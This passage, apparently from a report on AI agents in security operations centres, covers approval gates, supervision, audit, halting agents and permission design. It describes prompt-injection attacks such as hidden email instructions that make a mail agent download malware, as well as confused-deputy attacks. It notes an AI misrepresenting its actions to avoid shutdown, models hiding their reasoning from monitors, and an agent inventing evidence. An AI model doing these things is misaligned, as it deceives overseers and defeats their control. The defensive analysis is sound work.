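The analysts kept at least part of the companion's text on 91% of the tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. They often filed the evidence almost unchanged and deleted the recommended action. Of the 40 alerts the companion called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of connection, which looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no tool for getting that information.

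The analysts also wanted to see where the evidence came from. They barely used the companion until the researchers added screenshots of the original sources. Its share of the SOC's tickets then rose to almost half in the final weeks. In one case the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking for its source.

The three heaviest users thought the companion saved them time, and the researchers estimated the saving at 30–50%. That estimate is based on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took without the companion. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion and read its drafts before reaching their own verdicts. The 67% therefore measures agreement, and the hospital can't use it to determine how often such an agent would be right.

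Hahn and colleagues spent six months with 18 participants in the SOC of a multinational company. The researchers built tools that drafted incident reports, wrote log searches and found machines that had stopped reporting to the security platform. For missing machines, the tool drafted an email to the owner and waited for an analyst to edit or send it. To save much work, the tool also needed to fetch data from internal systems by itself. The company's AI governance team had not approved that access, and still had not after further talks, so analysts kept supplying the data by hand. The researchers observed adoption and collected opinions, but did not measure accuracy or time saved in a controlled test.

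In both 2026 studies, the researchers had built the tools they studied, and the two research teams shared members. More importantly, none of the three field studies let AI contain an attack. They are good evidence that analysts value AI for gathering and explaining evidence, but they reveal little about how a team would divide the work if its agent could also act. Interviews with 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) suggest that their worries would change. As they delegated more to AI, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks by relying on it too heavily.

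### Competence and standing

In their May 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical operations. Only nine of the 87 core studies they reviewed used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC, and only one tested a system in more than one environment.

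Later results from Tsegai et al. and Kassianik et al. are more encouraging, but they come from benchmarks, and the survey's main criticism was that researchers had too many benchmarks and too little evidence from the field. The newer results are good evidence for letting agents triage and investigate, but weaker evidence for letting them shut down servers, which none of these benchmarks tested.

The case for more delegation still rests on speed, since ransomware could spread through the hospital before the analyst is fully awake. As of July, however, the NCSC had not yet detected an attack by a fully autonomous AI system, Asokan reported in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (2026).

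Ndichu and colleagues say analysts contribute understanding of context, creative thinking about attackers, the ability to recognise new threats, and ethical accountability. The first three are skills, and an agent could in principle become better at them than people are. Accountability depends on position rather than skill. For example, a hospital's board answers for a ransom payment even if an agent could predict the consequences better.

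People may keep a task for reasons of competence, because agents do it badly, or of standing, because the decision needs someone who has the right to make it on behalf of the people it affects and who must answer to them for it. To tell which reason applies, a team can ask whether it would still want a person to decide if the agent never got the facts wrong.

If the agent's triage were always right about which alerts were harmless, the hospital would gain nothing from having an analyst confirm each one. The university in Banstola and colleagues' study requires an analyst to close every ticket and take responsibility for it, but an organisation could instead hold someone responsible for the agent's triage as a whole. Whether a human needs to decide if an intruder has gone also depends on the agent's competence, as does the need for a human in most of the review of a patch.

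These tasks will shrink as models improve, and some can shrink sooner. The university's companion was uncertain about harmless connections because it lacked a fact about the students, which the SOC could add to the companion's instructions today.

The board would still decide whether to pay a ransom even if the agent's forecasts were perfect. It would also still decide whether to notify a regulator, because notification commits the hospital to an account of what happened. A good enough agent could determine alone whether the intruder has reached the medication server, since that is a question of fact, but the clinical director decides how much risk to accept for tonight's patients in order to protect next week's.

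Instead of making this decision at 02:15, she could have made it months earlier by signing a rule that the agent should shut the server down if several independent sensors report mass encryption. The agent would then act in seconds, but the decision would still be hers. Standing therefore requires less human presence during an incident if the right people have considered the case beforehand. They won't have foreseen every case, so somebody must be available for the rest.

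Organisations can also misuse the idea of standing. A manager who dislikes the agent might claim that only a person may isolate a laptop, when the real reason is habit. A clinical director who agrees at night to the only recommendation she is given has hardly made a decision, even though she has the standing to make it. The agent should give her the main options and explain how each would affect the wards. A better model would not change who has standing, though legislators or the hospital's board could.

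The table sets out how the hospital might record these decision rights. Other organisations would draw some of the lines elsewhere.

| Task | What the agent may do alone | What a person decides | Why a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Escalate any alert; close one with positive evidence that it is harmless | Analyst: unclear alerts | Competence |
| Log search | Search all security logs | Analyst: whether the search was wide enough | Competence |
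| Isolating laptops | Isolate up to five office laptops per incident | Analyst: any more, and any on a ward | Competence |
| Disabling an administrator's account | List what depends on the account | Analyst: whether to disable it | Competence |
| Shutting down a clinical server | Block its internet connection; follow a shutdown rule signed in advance | Clinical director: any other shutdown | Both |
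| Preserving evidence | Copy memory and logs | Incident commander: whether to delay other steps; lawyer: what to keep and who sees it | Both |
| Restoring systems | Check backups; rebuild laptops released for wiping | Managers: which services return first; head of security: when to reconnect | Both |
| Notifying regulators | Draft the timeline | Data protection officer: whether to notify, and the final text | Standing |
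| Ransom | Estimate recovery time | Board: whether to pay | Standing |
| Public statement | Check the draft against the evidence | Chief executive: the final text | Standing |
| Finding flaws | Scan code and test systems | Security engineer: which findings are real and urgent | Competence |
| Writing a patch | Write and test it on a copy | Developer: whether it is sound | Competence |
| Deploying a patch | Install it on test machines | System owner: whether and when to install it on live systems | Both |
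| Hunting for intruders | Run searches | Senior analyst: what to look for, and what an empty result means | Competence |
| Changing detection rules | Draft and test rules; activate rules that only produce alerts, within a limit | Engineer: rules that block or remove things, and switching any rule off | Competence |

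## Human approval, supervision and the power to stop an agent

In the hospital's table, people keep many decisions, but naming an analyst or a clinical director as the decision-maker doesn't ensure that they control the agent. They need the right information and enough time to use it, and the agent has to behave safely when they don't answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want people to approve actions beforehand, monitor them live with the power to interrupt them, and audit them afterwards with a way to reverse them. These controls fail in different ways, so an agent that can do serious damage usually needs more than one of them.

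### Approval beforehand

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where an agent must wait for a person's approval before acting. When the hospital's agent wants to disable the administrator's account, it sends the analyst a request. If the request reads "Suspicious account, disable? Yes/No", she can only go by the agent's reputation. A better request names the exact account and action, shows the evidence, lists the services that depend on the account and explains how to undo the change. It also lists the searches that found nothing and estimates what an intruder could do if she waits ten minutes.

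The evidence should include the original log entries as well as the agent's description of them. The joint guidance calls for agents that show where the key parts of an answer came from. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts use an agent's output more readily when they can easily verify it. If checking the agent's work takes longer than doing the work by hand, the agent saves no time. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, one analyst warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable, and an engineer observed that a model can reason persuasively towards a wrong answer.

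An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If the reviewer agrees to disable one account and the agent then finds three more, it should ask again before disabling those. The approval should also expire. Permission given at 02:10 to disable an account should no longer hold at 09:00, when the administrator may need that account to restore the backups.

How long an approver has to decide depends on how quickly the harm of waiting grows. An approver may have two minutes when an intruder is using an account, but an engineer can take a day to decide about an unused firewall rule. An approval gate fails if the answer comes too late, or if the approver answers promptly without judging the request.

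### When nobody answers

Every approval step needs a rule for what the agent does if nobody responds. The joint guidance recommends fail-safe defaults, under which an agent stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain. This works well for deletions, since keeping a file overnight rarely does harm, but less well for containment, because an intruder may be free to continue while the agent waits.

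The safe default therefore depends on the action. If the analyst doesn't answer within two minutes, the hospital's agent could call the incident commander. Meanwhile, it could block the medication server's internet connection, but it would shut the server down only if a rule signed by the clinical director allowed it. Silence should never count as consent by accident, for example because a vendor's default setting approves requests that time out.

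Ransomware can take down the chat system that carries approval requests, and an intruder who controls an analyst's chat account could approve them. The hospital therefore needs another channel, such as a phone call to a known number. The joint guidance also recommends designing agents to keep working in part when some functions fail. For example, an agent that can't reach a reviewer can still search logs and copy evidence.

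Organisations use second approvers in two ways. A backup approver answers when the usual one can't, which shortens the wait. Dual approval requires two people to agree, which takes longer but may catch more mistakes. If each reviewer misses half of all wrong actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter of wrong actions will get past both. In practice their mistakes are often related, because both read the same incomplete evidence from the same agent or because one trusts the other to have checked. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer.

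Dual approval is easiest for work that isn't urgent. One analyst in the interviews described releasing a playbook only after at least two people had approved it. Because this review happens in advance, people can take hours to check a rule without slowing the agent when it later applies it.

### The queue behind the gate

A gate that works for one request may fail for a hundred. The following figures are an illustration. Suppose one reviewer needs an average of three minutes per request and can therefore clear 20 an hour. In the standard single-server queueing model, requests arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the reviewer takes requests in order. If λ is the number of requests an hour and μ is the number the reviewer can clear, the average wait before a review begins, in hours, is:

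λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

At 15 requests an hour, that is 15 / (20 × 5) = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. At 19 it is 19 / (20 × 1) = 0.95 hours, or 57 minutes.

| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 33% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 80% |

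For a reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour, an increase of about a quarter, from 15 to 19 an hour, makes the average wait six times as long. Requests arrive in clumps, and the reviewer needs spare time to clear each clump before the next one. The increase cuts her spare capacity from five requests an hour to one. At 20 or more requests an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

These are long-run averages. If a reviewer starts a shift with an empty queue, the average wait would take many hours to reach 57 minutes. During an attack, however, requests don't arrive independently. If the agent finds 30 infected machines at once and asks about each, the last request waits about 87 minutes.

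A reviewer facing a long queue may also be tempted to hurry. If she cuts her average review from three minutes to two, the wait at 19 requests an hour falls from 57 minutes to about three and a half. People notice the shorter wait immediately, but they may not discover the mistakes she now misses for weeks. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering too many requests, has the same effect even if she doesn't decide to hurry.

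At 19 requests an hour, a second reviewer who shares the queue would cut the average wait to under a minute. But if both reviewers had to check every request, each would still face 19 an hour, and the queue would be no shorter.

The other remedy is to ask for approval less often. Mohsin and colleagues cited an average of 4,484 alerts a day for a SOC. If every alert led to one request that took three minutes to review, the reviews would take 224 hours a day and require more than nine reviewers on duty at all times. If only one alert in twenty led to a request, a single reviewer on duty would receive about nine an hour, and the average wait would be under three minutes. Approval gates are therefore practical only for a small share of an agent's actions, so it matters to reserve them for those that could do serious or lasting damage.

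An agent can also combine similar approval requests into one, such as a request to isolate twelve laptops that ran the same script. This saves time, but one careless approval then affects all twelve. The request should list every machine and let the reviewer remove any that may need to stay online, such as a laptop at a nurses' station.

### Supervision during the action

A supervisor sees the agent's actions as they happen, usually as a stream of log entries with alerts for anything unusual. The time to intervene runs from when an action appears until its harm becomes permanent, which may be hours for a quarantined email. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, so a supervisor would have had almost no chance to stop it.

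An agent that needs approval stops when its reviewer is absent, but a supervised agent carries on when nobody is watching. A SOC that replaces approval with supervision therefore has to plan for lapses, such as when the analyst spends ten minutes on the phone. It could require her to confirm every 15 minutes that she is watching, and limit the agent to reading logs if she doesn't. She might confirm without looking, but the check would at least detect a long absence.

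Automatic pauses help more, because they don't depend on the analyst's attention. The joint guidance recommends monitoring that automatically pauses an agent when its behaviour departs from rules or an established pattern, and mechanisms that restrict its permissions when it does something unexpected. The hospital's agent might pause after three isolations in a minute. The analyst would then have time to understand what it was doing, instead of falling behind a fast stream of entries.

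The agencies warn that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitored area, where the supervisor cannot see what they do. If the agent hands a job to a cloud service, the supervisor may see only the instruction. The agent's own explanations are also becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. This makes the independent system logs more important to a supervisor.

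Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Few organisations could claim to understand everything a current model does, so they will have to rely on monitoring and containment to make up for much of what they don't understand. An agent that can act faster than the organisation can contain it should have less authority.

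### Audit afterwards

An auditor has more information than anyone could have had at the time, and hours or days to think. By the next morning, the hospital may know whether an isolated laptop was infected and whether the ward managed without it. But any harm has already happened, and the audit can help prevent the next mistake only if it leads to a change in the agent's limits or instructions.

Audit is the easiest control to neglect because work continues without it. People waiting for an approval will complain if the request goes unanswered, but an unread log delays nobody, so the lapse can go unnoticed.

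A small audit sample can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent closes 1,000 alerts in a week and wrongly dismisses 20 of them. If the auditor checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about one in three. Checking 150 raises it to about 96%. At three minutes each, that takes seven and a half hours, which is reasonable for decisions that no one else will see.

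A random sample shows how the agent usually performs, but it may miss rare disasters. The joint guidance recommends prioritising high-risk incidents, including those where a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. Refused actions show what the agent would have done unsupervised.

The auditor should examine the reviewers' decisions too. A 99% approval rate may mean that nearly all the agent's requests are sound or that the analyst has stopped reading them. To tell the difference, the hospital can occasionally insert a fake request that a careful reviewer should refuse, such as isolating a server that the evidence doesn't mention. The system would not carry out the fake request even if the analyst approved it. The share of fake requests that reviewers refuse measures how well the approval step works, provided the fakes are as plausible as the agent's real mistakes.

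### Halting an agent

Approval and supervision both depend on the power to stop an agent. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. As Turner reports, the agency warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and it suggests controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its communication with the underlying model.

An agent is usually spread over several systems. One program runs the investigation, a model on another computer chooses the next step, and security tools carry out the commands. Closing the window where an analyst watches the agent may not stop any of them. Banstola and colleagues ran their companion on a server so that an investigation would continue after an analyst closed her laptop. They also set a time limit, after which the system ended the run and reported it as failed. Their companion could only read data, so a runaway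 investigation wasted time but changed nothing.

For an agent that can change systems, a halt needs several steps:

1. *Stop new actions.* Cut the agent off from the model and the network, and withdraw the credentials it uses to command other systems.
2. *Stop its helpers.* Some agents create other agents to do part of a job, and those may keep running after the original stops.
3. *Cancel work in progress.* A playbook may still be working through a list of laptops, and a deletion may be scheduled for midnight.
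4. *Keep the protection in place.* Machines that the agent isolated should stay isolated until a person has checked them. If a halt reconnected them all, an intruder would have good reason to provoke one.
5. *Save the records.* Investigators will need the logs and the agent's memory to find out what went wrong.
6. *Hand over the work.* An analyst has to know which machines the agent had dealt with and which it hadn't reached.

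The switch must not depend on systems that the agent might break. Cloudflare's engineers learned this when the tool they needed to restore R2 depended on R2. The analyst should also use logs from outside the agent to confirm that it has stopped. The joint guidance warns that an AI system may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and a software fault could also make a running agent appear to have stopped.

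An attack continues after the hospital halts its defensive agent, so the hospital could first remove only the agent's power to change anything and let it keep searching. If the hospital suspects that an intruder controls the agent, it should remove all access, because even searches could help the intruder. Either way, tested playbooks and the on-call analyst have to take over. Any analyst on duty should be able to order a halt without asking permission, but only the accountable person should restart the agent, since somebody should have found the cause first.

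Teams should practise stopping an agent during a quiet period. They can give it a harmless repetitive task, order a halt, and measure the time until its last action appears in an independent log. At two actions a second, an agent that needs 90 seconds to stop can complete 180 more actions after the order.

### How well people review an agent's work

All these controls depend on people noticing an agent's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, makes that less likely. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this bias in a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

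Both errors could occur in a SOC. An analyst who watches an agent may miss what it doesn't flag, and one who approves its requests may accept a bad recommendation despite contrary evidence in the logs. But the experiment involved flying a simulated aircraft rather than triaging alerts, so it doesn't show how often a SOC's own analysts would make these errors.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, the study found that summaries written by the AI alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while collaboration between analysts and AI could reduce effort and make the summaries clearer and more consistent. This supports giving people a real part in the work. It also shows a risk in approval steps that give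 reviewers only a summary, since they can't notice a missing detail without going back to the evidence.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which information about an alert to examine. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend a verdict. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts under each of three conditions. With all the information, they got 34 of 52 classifications right. With only the assistant's selection, they got 45 right and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. When they could switch between the selection and the full information, they again got 34 right.

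On one of the hard alerts in each set, all 13 participants were wrong with the full information. Seven were right with the selection, and all 13 were wrong again in the third condition, when they could see everything. More information can therefore make reviewers less accurate, at least if they are inexperienced. However, the third condition always came last, so tiredness or the unfamiliar option may have contributed. An experienced analyst might also make better use of the extra data.

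Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which computer programs played the analysts. The programs accepted the assistant's suggestion whenever it raised their confidence. This made them more accurate overall, but it changed about 15 correct decisions to wrong ones. Eleven of these were false alarms, and four dismissed a real attack. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't measure automation bias, but it does show a danger in any rule that accepts the more confident answer, whether a program or a tired analyst applies it.

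*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost all the interviews, over-reliance (trusting the AI so much that people stop checking it) received the highest risk rating. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. One manager expected reviews to lapse gradually, because when the tool works well people skip a check to make things easier, then skip it "again and again".

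The participants blamed inexperience, habit, growing trust, time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive but wrong explanations, and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision. Some of these causes make others harder to fix. Several practitioners thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, but others thought the models helped junior staff most. One analyst feared that people who grow up with the tools would lose the skills needed to check them.

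These worries are informed, but they don't measure how often analysts approve mistakes. Over-reliance may also have become more prominent because it was one of five listed risks that the researchers asked everyone to rate, although participants had already raised concerns about LLMs before seeing the list. The researchers call for an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, while the model's reasoning, sources and stated confidence vary.

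A SOC can reduce the risk without waiting for that experiment, for example by having the reviewer record her own view of the evidence before the system shows the agent's recommendation. Singh and colleagues note that delaying a recommendation can reduce over-reliance but may lead people to rely on it too little, especially experienced analysts who distrust AI. The delay also slows each review, so it suits a few serious requests better than a long queue.

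### The dispute over the human in the loop

Security practitioners disagree about how much to rely on human approval. Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that securing agents requires human authorisation that others can verify. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also wants a person to judge every defensive action before it is taken. Kim Hammar, a researcher who helped build an AI system for incident response, told Help Net Security in *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* that complete autonomy is unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much between organisations.

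Some practical evidence supports this position. According to ICAEW, an AISI incident report identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in a test case. This single case shows that review isn't always a formality, but not how often it would succeed.

On the other side, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported from the Black Hat security conference, when companies expected to deploy agents by the thousands. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants defenders to let AI detect and repair threats at machine speed. The practitioners interviewed were also divided. One analyst thought automated responses were too risky, while another thought delay was riskier because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Security chiefs called automation essential because of the volume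 of alerts.

The best argument against requiring human approval for every action is that a reviewer who can't keep up adds delay and false assurance without adding judgement. Her approval may make the organisation less safe if managers relax other controls because "a human approves everything", and she may be blamed when something goes wrong. People would have more influence if they set the agent's limits carefully in advance, watched for breaches and audited the results.

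Supporters of approval can reply that this objection applies to a badly designed approval process. A reviewer who receives three well-prepared requests a night can think about each one. Limits set in advance also fail in cases nobody foresaw, and an attacker will look for those cases. Critics can answer that an agent should refer unusual cases to a person, but that works only if the agent recognises them as unusual.

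The two sides disagree less about rare, irreversible actions than their slogans suggest. They differ most over actions that are serious and urgent, such as isolating the hospital's medication server. Whether a human should approve such an action first depends partly on how many wrong actions the SOC's reviewers stop and how much damage occurs while the agent waits, both of which the SOC can estimate.

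The earlier calculation for the server can include both. Let c be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and assume that she never refuses a right one. As before, p is the chance that the detection is right, D is the damage from waiting and F is the damage from a mistaken isolation. Waiting for approval has the lower expected cost when:

c > (p × D) / ((1 − p) × F)

With the earlier invented amounts (a 70% chance of being right, 100,000 for delay and 400,000 for a mistake), a reviewer has to stop more than 70,000 / 120,000, or about 58%, of wrong actions to justify the wait. If a long queue doubles the damage from delay to 200,000, the threshold rises to 117%, so even a reviewer who stops every wrong action doesn't justify the wait.

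The hospital could estimate c with fake requests and the wait from its own records. If the gate fails the test, the hospital can shorten the queue, improve the evidence or let the agent take a narrower action without approval. The calculation doesn't settle decisions that people keep because of their standing, such as whether to pay a ransom. Those decisions are rare, so a queue is seldom the problem.

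## Enforcing decision rights through identities and permissions

An approval gate works only if the agent can't go around it. Suppose a company tells its anti-phishing agent to ask before permanently deleting mail, but gives it a mail account that can delete anything. The agent may lose the instruction during a long task, misread it, or follow an attacker's instructions instead. To enforce this decision right, the company has to build the limit into software that the agent can't change and that every deletion must pass through.

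Software can enforce a decision right only if the right depends on facts the software can check, such as which agent sent a request, how many mailboxes it covers and whether an analyst approved it. Software can't check whether a message is phishing, which is the judgement the company wanted the agent to make. It can therefore enforce "delete only messages that an employee has reported and an analyst has approved for deletion", but not "delete only phishing messages".

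The table turns an invented decision right into settings. The gateway is a program that sits between the agent and the mail system.

| Written rule | Setting that enforces it |
|---|---|
| The agent may delete only messages that an employee has reported | The gateway looks for the message in the list of reports |
| An analyst approves each deletion | Only the gateway can delete mail, and it waits for the analyst's approval |
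| A deletion may cover at most fifty mailboxes | The gateway counts the mailboxes in each request and in each case |
| The agent may not touch the legal department's mail | The agent's identity has no access to those mailboxes |
| The permission ends on 31 March | The gateway refuses the agent's requests after that date |

### One deletion, step by step

An employee reports a fake invoice with a malicious attachment. The agent finds copies in forty mailboxes, quarantines them and proposes to delete them permanently.

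The program that runs the agent first proves its identity to the gateway. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with unique keys or certificates. They also want organisations to refuse access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. The program should keep the keys out of the text that the model reads, so that an attacker cannot get the model to reveal them.

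This step fails if the agent uses a person's account. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes people sharing their own credentials with agents as a common pattern. If the phishing agent runs under the analyst's account, the gateway can't distinguish the agent's requests from the analyst's, and the agent may be able to approve its own deletions.

The agent then submits a structured request that specifies permanent deletion, the message's identifier, the forty mailboxes and the case number. If it could instead write "clean up the invoice emails", another component, probably another AI model, would have to decide what that covers.

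Next, the gateway sends the request to a policy decision point, a service that compares requests with the recorded grants. This service is ordinary code with no language model, so it would reject a request for sixty mailboxes however persuasive the agent's explanation was. The request for forty meets every condition except the analyst's approval, so the gateway holds it.

The analyst sees the message and the list of mailboxes. She removes two because their owners need to show the message to the police, and approves the other 38. The gateway stores a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of the request she approved. If the agent later changes the list, the fingerprint won't match and the approval won't apply.

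The gateway checks the grant again before it deletes anything, because an hour may have passed since the first check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer support agent whose system checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over one of the agent's tools, and the agent keeps relying on old "allow" decisions to reach functions that should require a new check. A phishing agent with the same fault could keep deleting mail for hours after the company withdrew its permission.

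The gateway then uses a credential that works only for this deletion and expires within minutes. The mail system deletes the 38 copies and reports the result. The agent learns the outcome but never holds the credential.

Finally, the gateway logs the agent's identity, the employee's report, the exact request, the policy version, the analyst's name and the result for each mailbox. The gateway writes this log instead of the agent so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

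None of these steps shows that the message was phishing. If the employee reported a genuine invoice and the analyst approved the deletion without reading the message, the gateway would still delete it.

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. This is hard to apply to an agent that investigates, because an odd login may lead it from mail records to firewall logs and then to files on a laptop. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. A SOC can work around the problem by giving the agent fairly wide read access and letting it make changes only when a particular task requires them.

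Unlike most office agents, a security agent needs access to the system that manages accounts so that it can disable an intruder's account. That system may also hold the agent's own permissions, so if the agent can edit any account, it could widen its own authority. The company should therefore give it only a function that disables accounts, and that function should not work on the agents' own identities or the accounts of the people who supervise them.

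NIST warns in a post that even a tightly restricted agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. It also says that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, which is where a security agent searches. An old password in a script can thus give the agent authority that nobody decided to grant.

Many trial projects give an agent a long-lived API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service. Anyone who copies the key can use it too. A credential that expires quickly gives a thief less time to use it, and some newer credentials work only for a program that can also prove it holds a matching cryptographic key. But an agent making two deletions a second can still make 600 before a five-minute credential expires, unless the credential is valid only for one approved request.

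An agent may also ask a person for a password during a task. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, lets agents ask users for input but warns against requesting sensitive information this way. Analysts should treat such a request as a possible attack, because a hijacked agent could phish its supervisor.

If one agent does two jobs, it needs a separate identity for each. Suppose the phishing agent also clears out former employees' mailboxes, which it may do without approval. With a single identity, it could use that permission to delete a phishing message without asking. Two identities prevent this as long as the agent can't choose between them. The event that starts the work, such as an employee's report or a notice from the personnel department, should determine which identity the agent gets.

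The company can also divide one job among several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". In the phishing example, the Reader would examine the message but could not change anything. The Orchestrator would plan the work and assign tasks, and the Actuator would submit the deletion requests. An attacker who hijacked the Reader couldn't use it to delete mail, but might still try to get the Actuator to do it.

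### Delegation and the confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a salesman wants to delete an embarrassing email that he sent to the whole company. He tells the help-desk agent that the email is phishing and asks it to have the email removed from every mailbox. The help-desk agent passes the request to the Actuator, which has permission to delete mail. Each agent has a valid identity and stays within its permissions, yet the salesman gets a deletion he had no right to order.

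To prevent this, delegation must never add authority. If G1 is the set of actions that the first party in a chain may take, G2 the set for the second, and so on, the chain as a whole may take only the actions in:

G = G1 ∩ G2 ∩ … ∩ Gn

The symbol ∩ means "and also in", so G contains only the actions that every member of the chain may take. The salesman may delete mail from his own mailbox. The help-desk agent may request deletions from any staff mailbox, and the Actuator may delete from any mailbox outside the legal department. The three sets have only the salesman's mailbox in common, so the Actuator may delete the email only from that mailbox.

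This rule would also block useful work if it applied to every request. An employee who reports real phishing has no right to delete the copies in colleagues' mailboxes either, but the company wants those copies gone. The solution is to treat the report as information, not an order. The report starts a workflow that has its own authority from the head of email security and always requires an analyst's approval. The salesman could still make a false report, but an analyst would see the message before the workflow acted on it.

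The gateway can apply the rule only if it can identify who started the chain. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would pass this information along the chain so that authority narrows at each step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Without that record, the Actuator's log would show only that another agent had made the request.

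### Why instructions can't be the boundary

A defender's agent has to read material that attackers wrote. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. An agent that never opens email is also exposed, because attackers can choose the file names, web addresses and commands that end up in security logs.

Better instructions won't solve this, according to David C's December 2025 NCSC post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Websites once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Developers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model doesn't distinguish between the two. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text it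 has received, whether its operator or an attacker wrote it.

Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking untrusted text or training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, but David C thinks they may well never prevent it completely. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. In the worst case, a successful injection lets the attacker use every tool the agent has. A team can therefore review an agent's permissions by imagining them in the hands of someone who sends phishing emails. A company might accept that risk if the agent can quarantine reported messages, but probably not if it can purge every mailbox.

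The post also repeats a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken strictly, the rule would make an anti-phishing agent useless, since a stranger who emails the company has no right to quarantine anything. Separate roles can provide much the same protection. The Reader has no powers while it reads the message, and it can return only a fixed form with a verdict and a few facts, with no space for a command. The surrounding program should fill in the message's identifier, because otherwise hidden text could make the Reader name a different message for deletion.

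An attacker can still influence the verdict. Hidden text might cause the Reader to classify a phishing message as harmless, and no permission setting would prevent that. The company also needs other evidence, such as results from a conventional tool that checks the links.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. As TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines them, the first three risks are goal hijack (malicious content changes an agent's objectives), tool misuse (an agent misuses legitimate tools), and identity and privilege abuse (access that an agent has inherited is reused, escalated or leaked). All three could occur in one attack on the phishing agent if hidden text changes its goal, the agent misuses its deletion tool, and an account with excessive permissions lets the deletion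 succeed. The gateway can stop the deletion, although it can't prevent the hijack.

Refused requests can also give early warning of an attack. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so David C recommends detecting and responding to failed tool calls. If the gateway refuses the phishing agent's request to read the finance director's mail, an analyst should check what the agent had just read.

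### A broker for searches

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) applies the same separation to searches of security data. In its design, AI plans a search, and a separate component called a query broker decides whether the search may run.

The paper's example is an alert about a suspicious scheduled task, a program set to run automatically at certain times. The analyst chooses the case and an approved time period, and describes what she suspects. The AI drafts a plan but cannot carry it out. The system then retrieves details of the available data and fills in a search template that engineers have already approved. The broker checks the data sources, permissions, time range, number of results and any sensitive fields. It can approve, modify or reject the query, or refer it to a person. If it approves, a read-only adapter runs the query and returns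 the results for the AI to explain.

A read-only search can do harm even though it can't delete a message or disconnect a server. A broad search may expose private data, run up a large cloud bill or slow down the system. A search that relies on outdated threat intelligence may lead the analyst to investigate the wrong machine. An attacker can also use prompt injection to steal data the agent can read, if the agent has a way to send it out. OWASP cites EchoLeak as a case in which hidden prompts could make an AI assistant silently leak data.

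The broker needs to limit the total number of rows an agent can retrieve as well as the number each query returns, because an agent limited to 500 rows per query can still collect 100,000 by running 200 queries. De La Cruz and colleagues include query budgets in their design.

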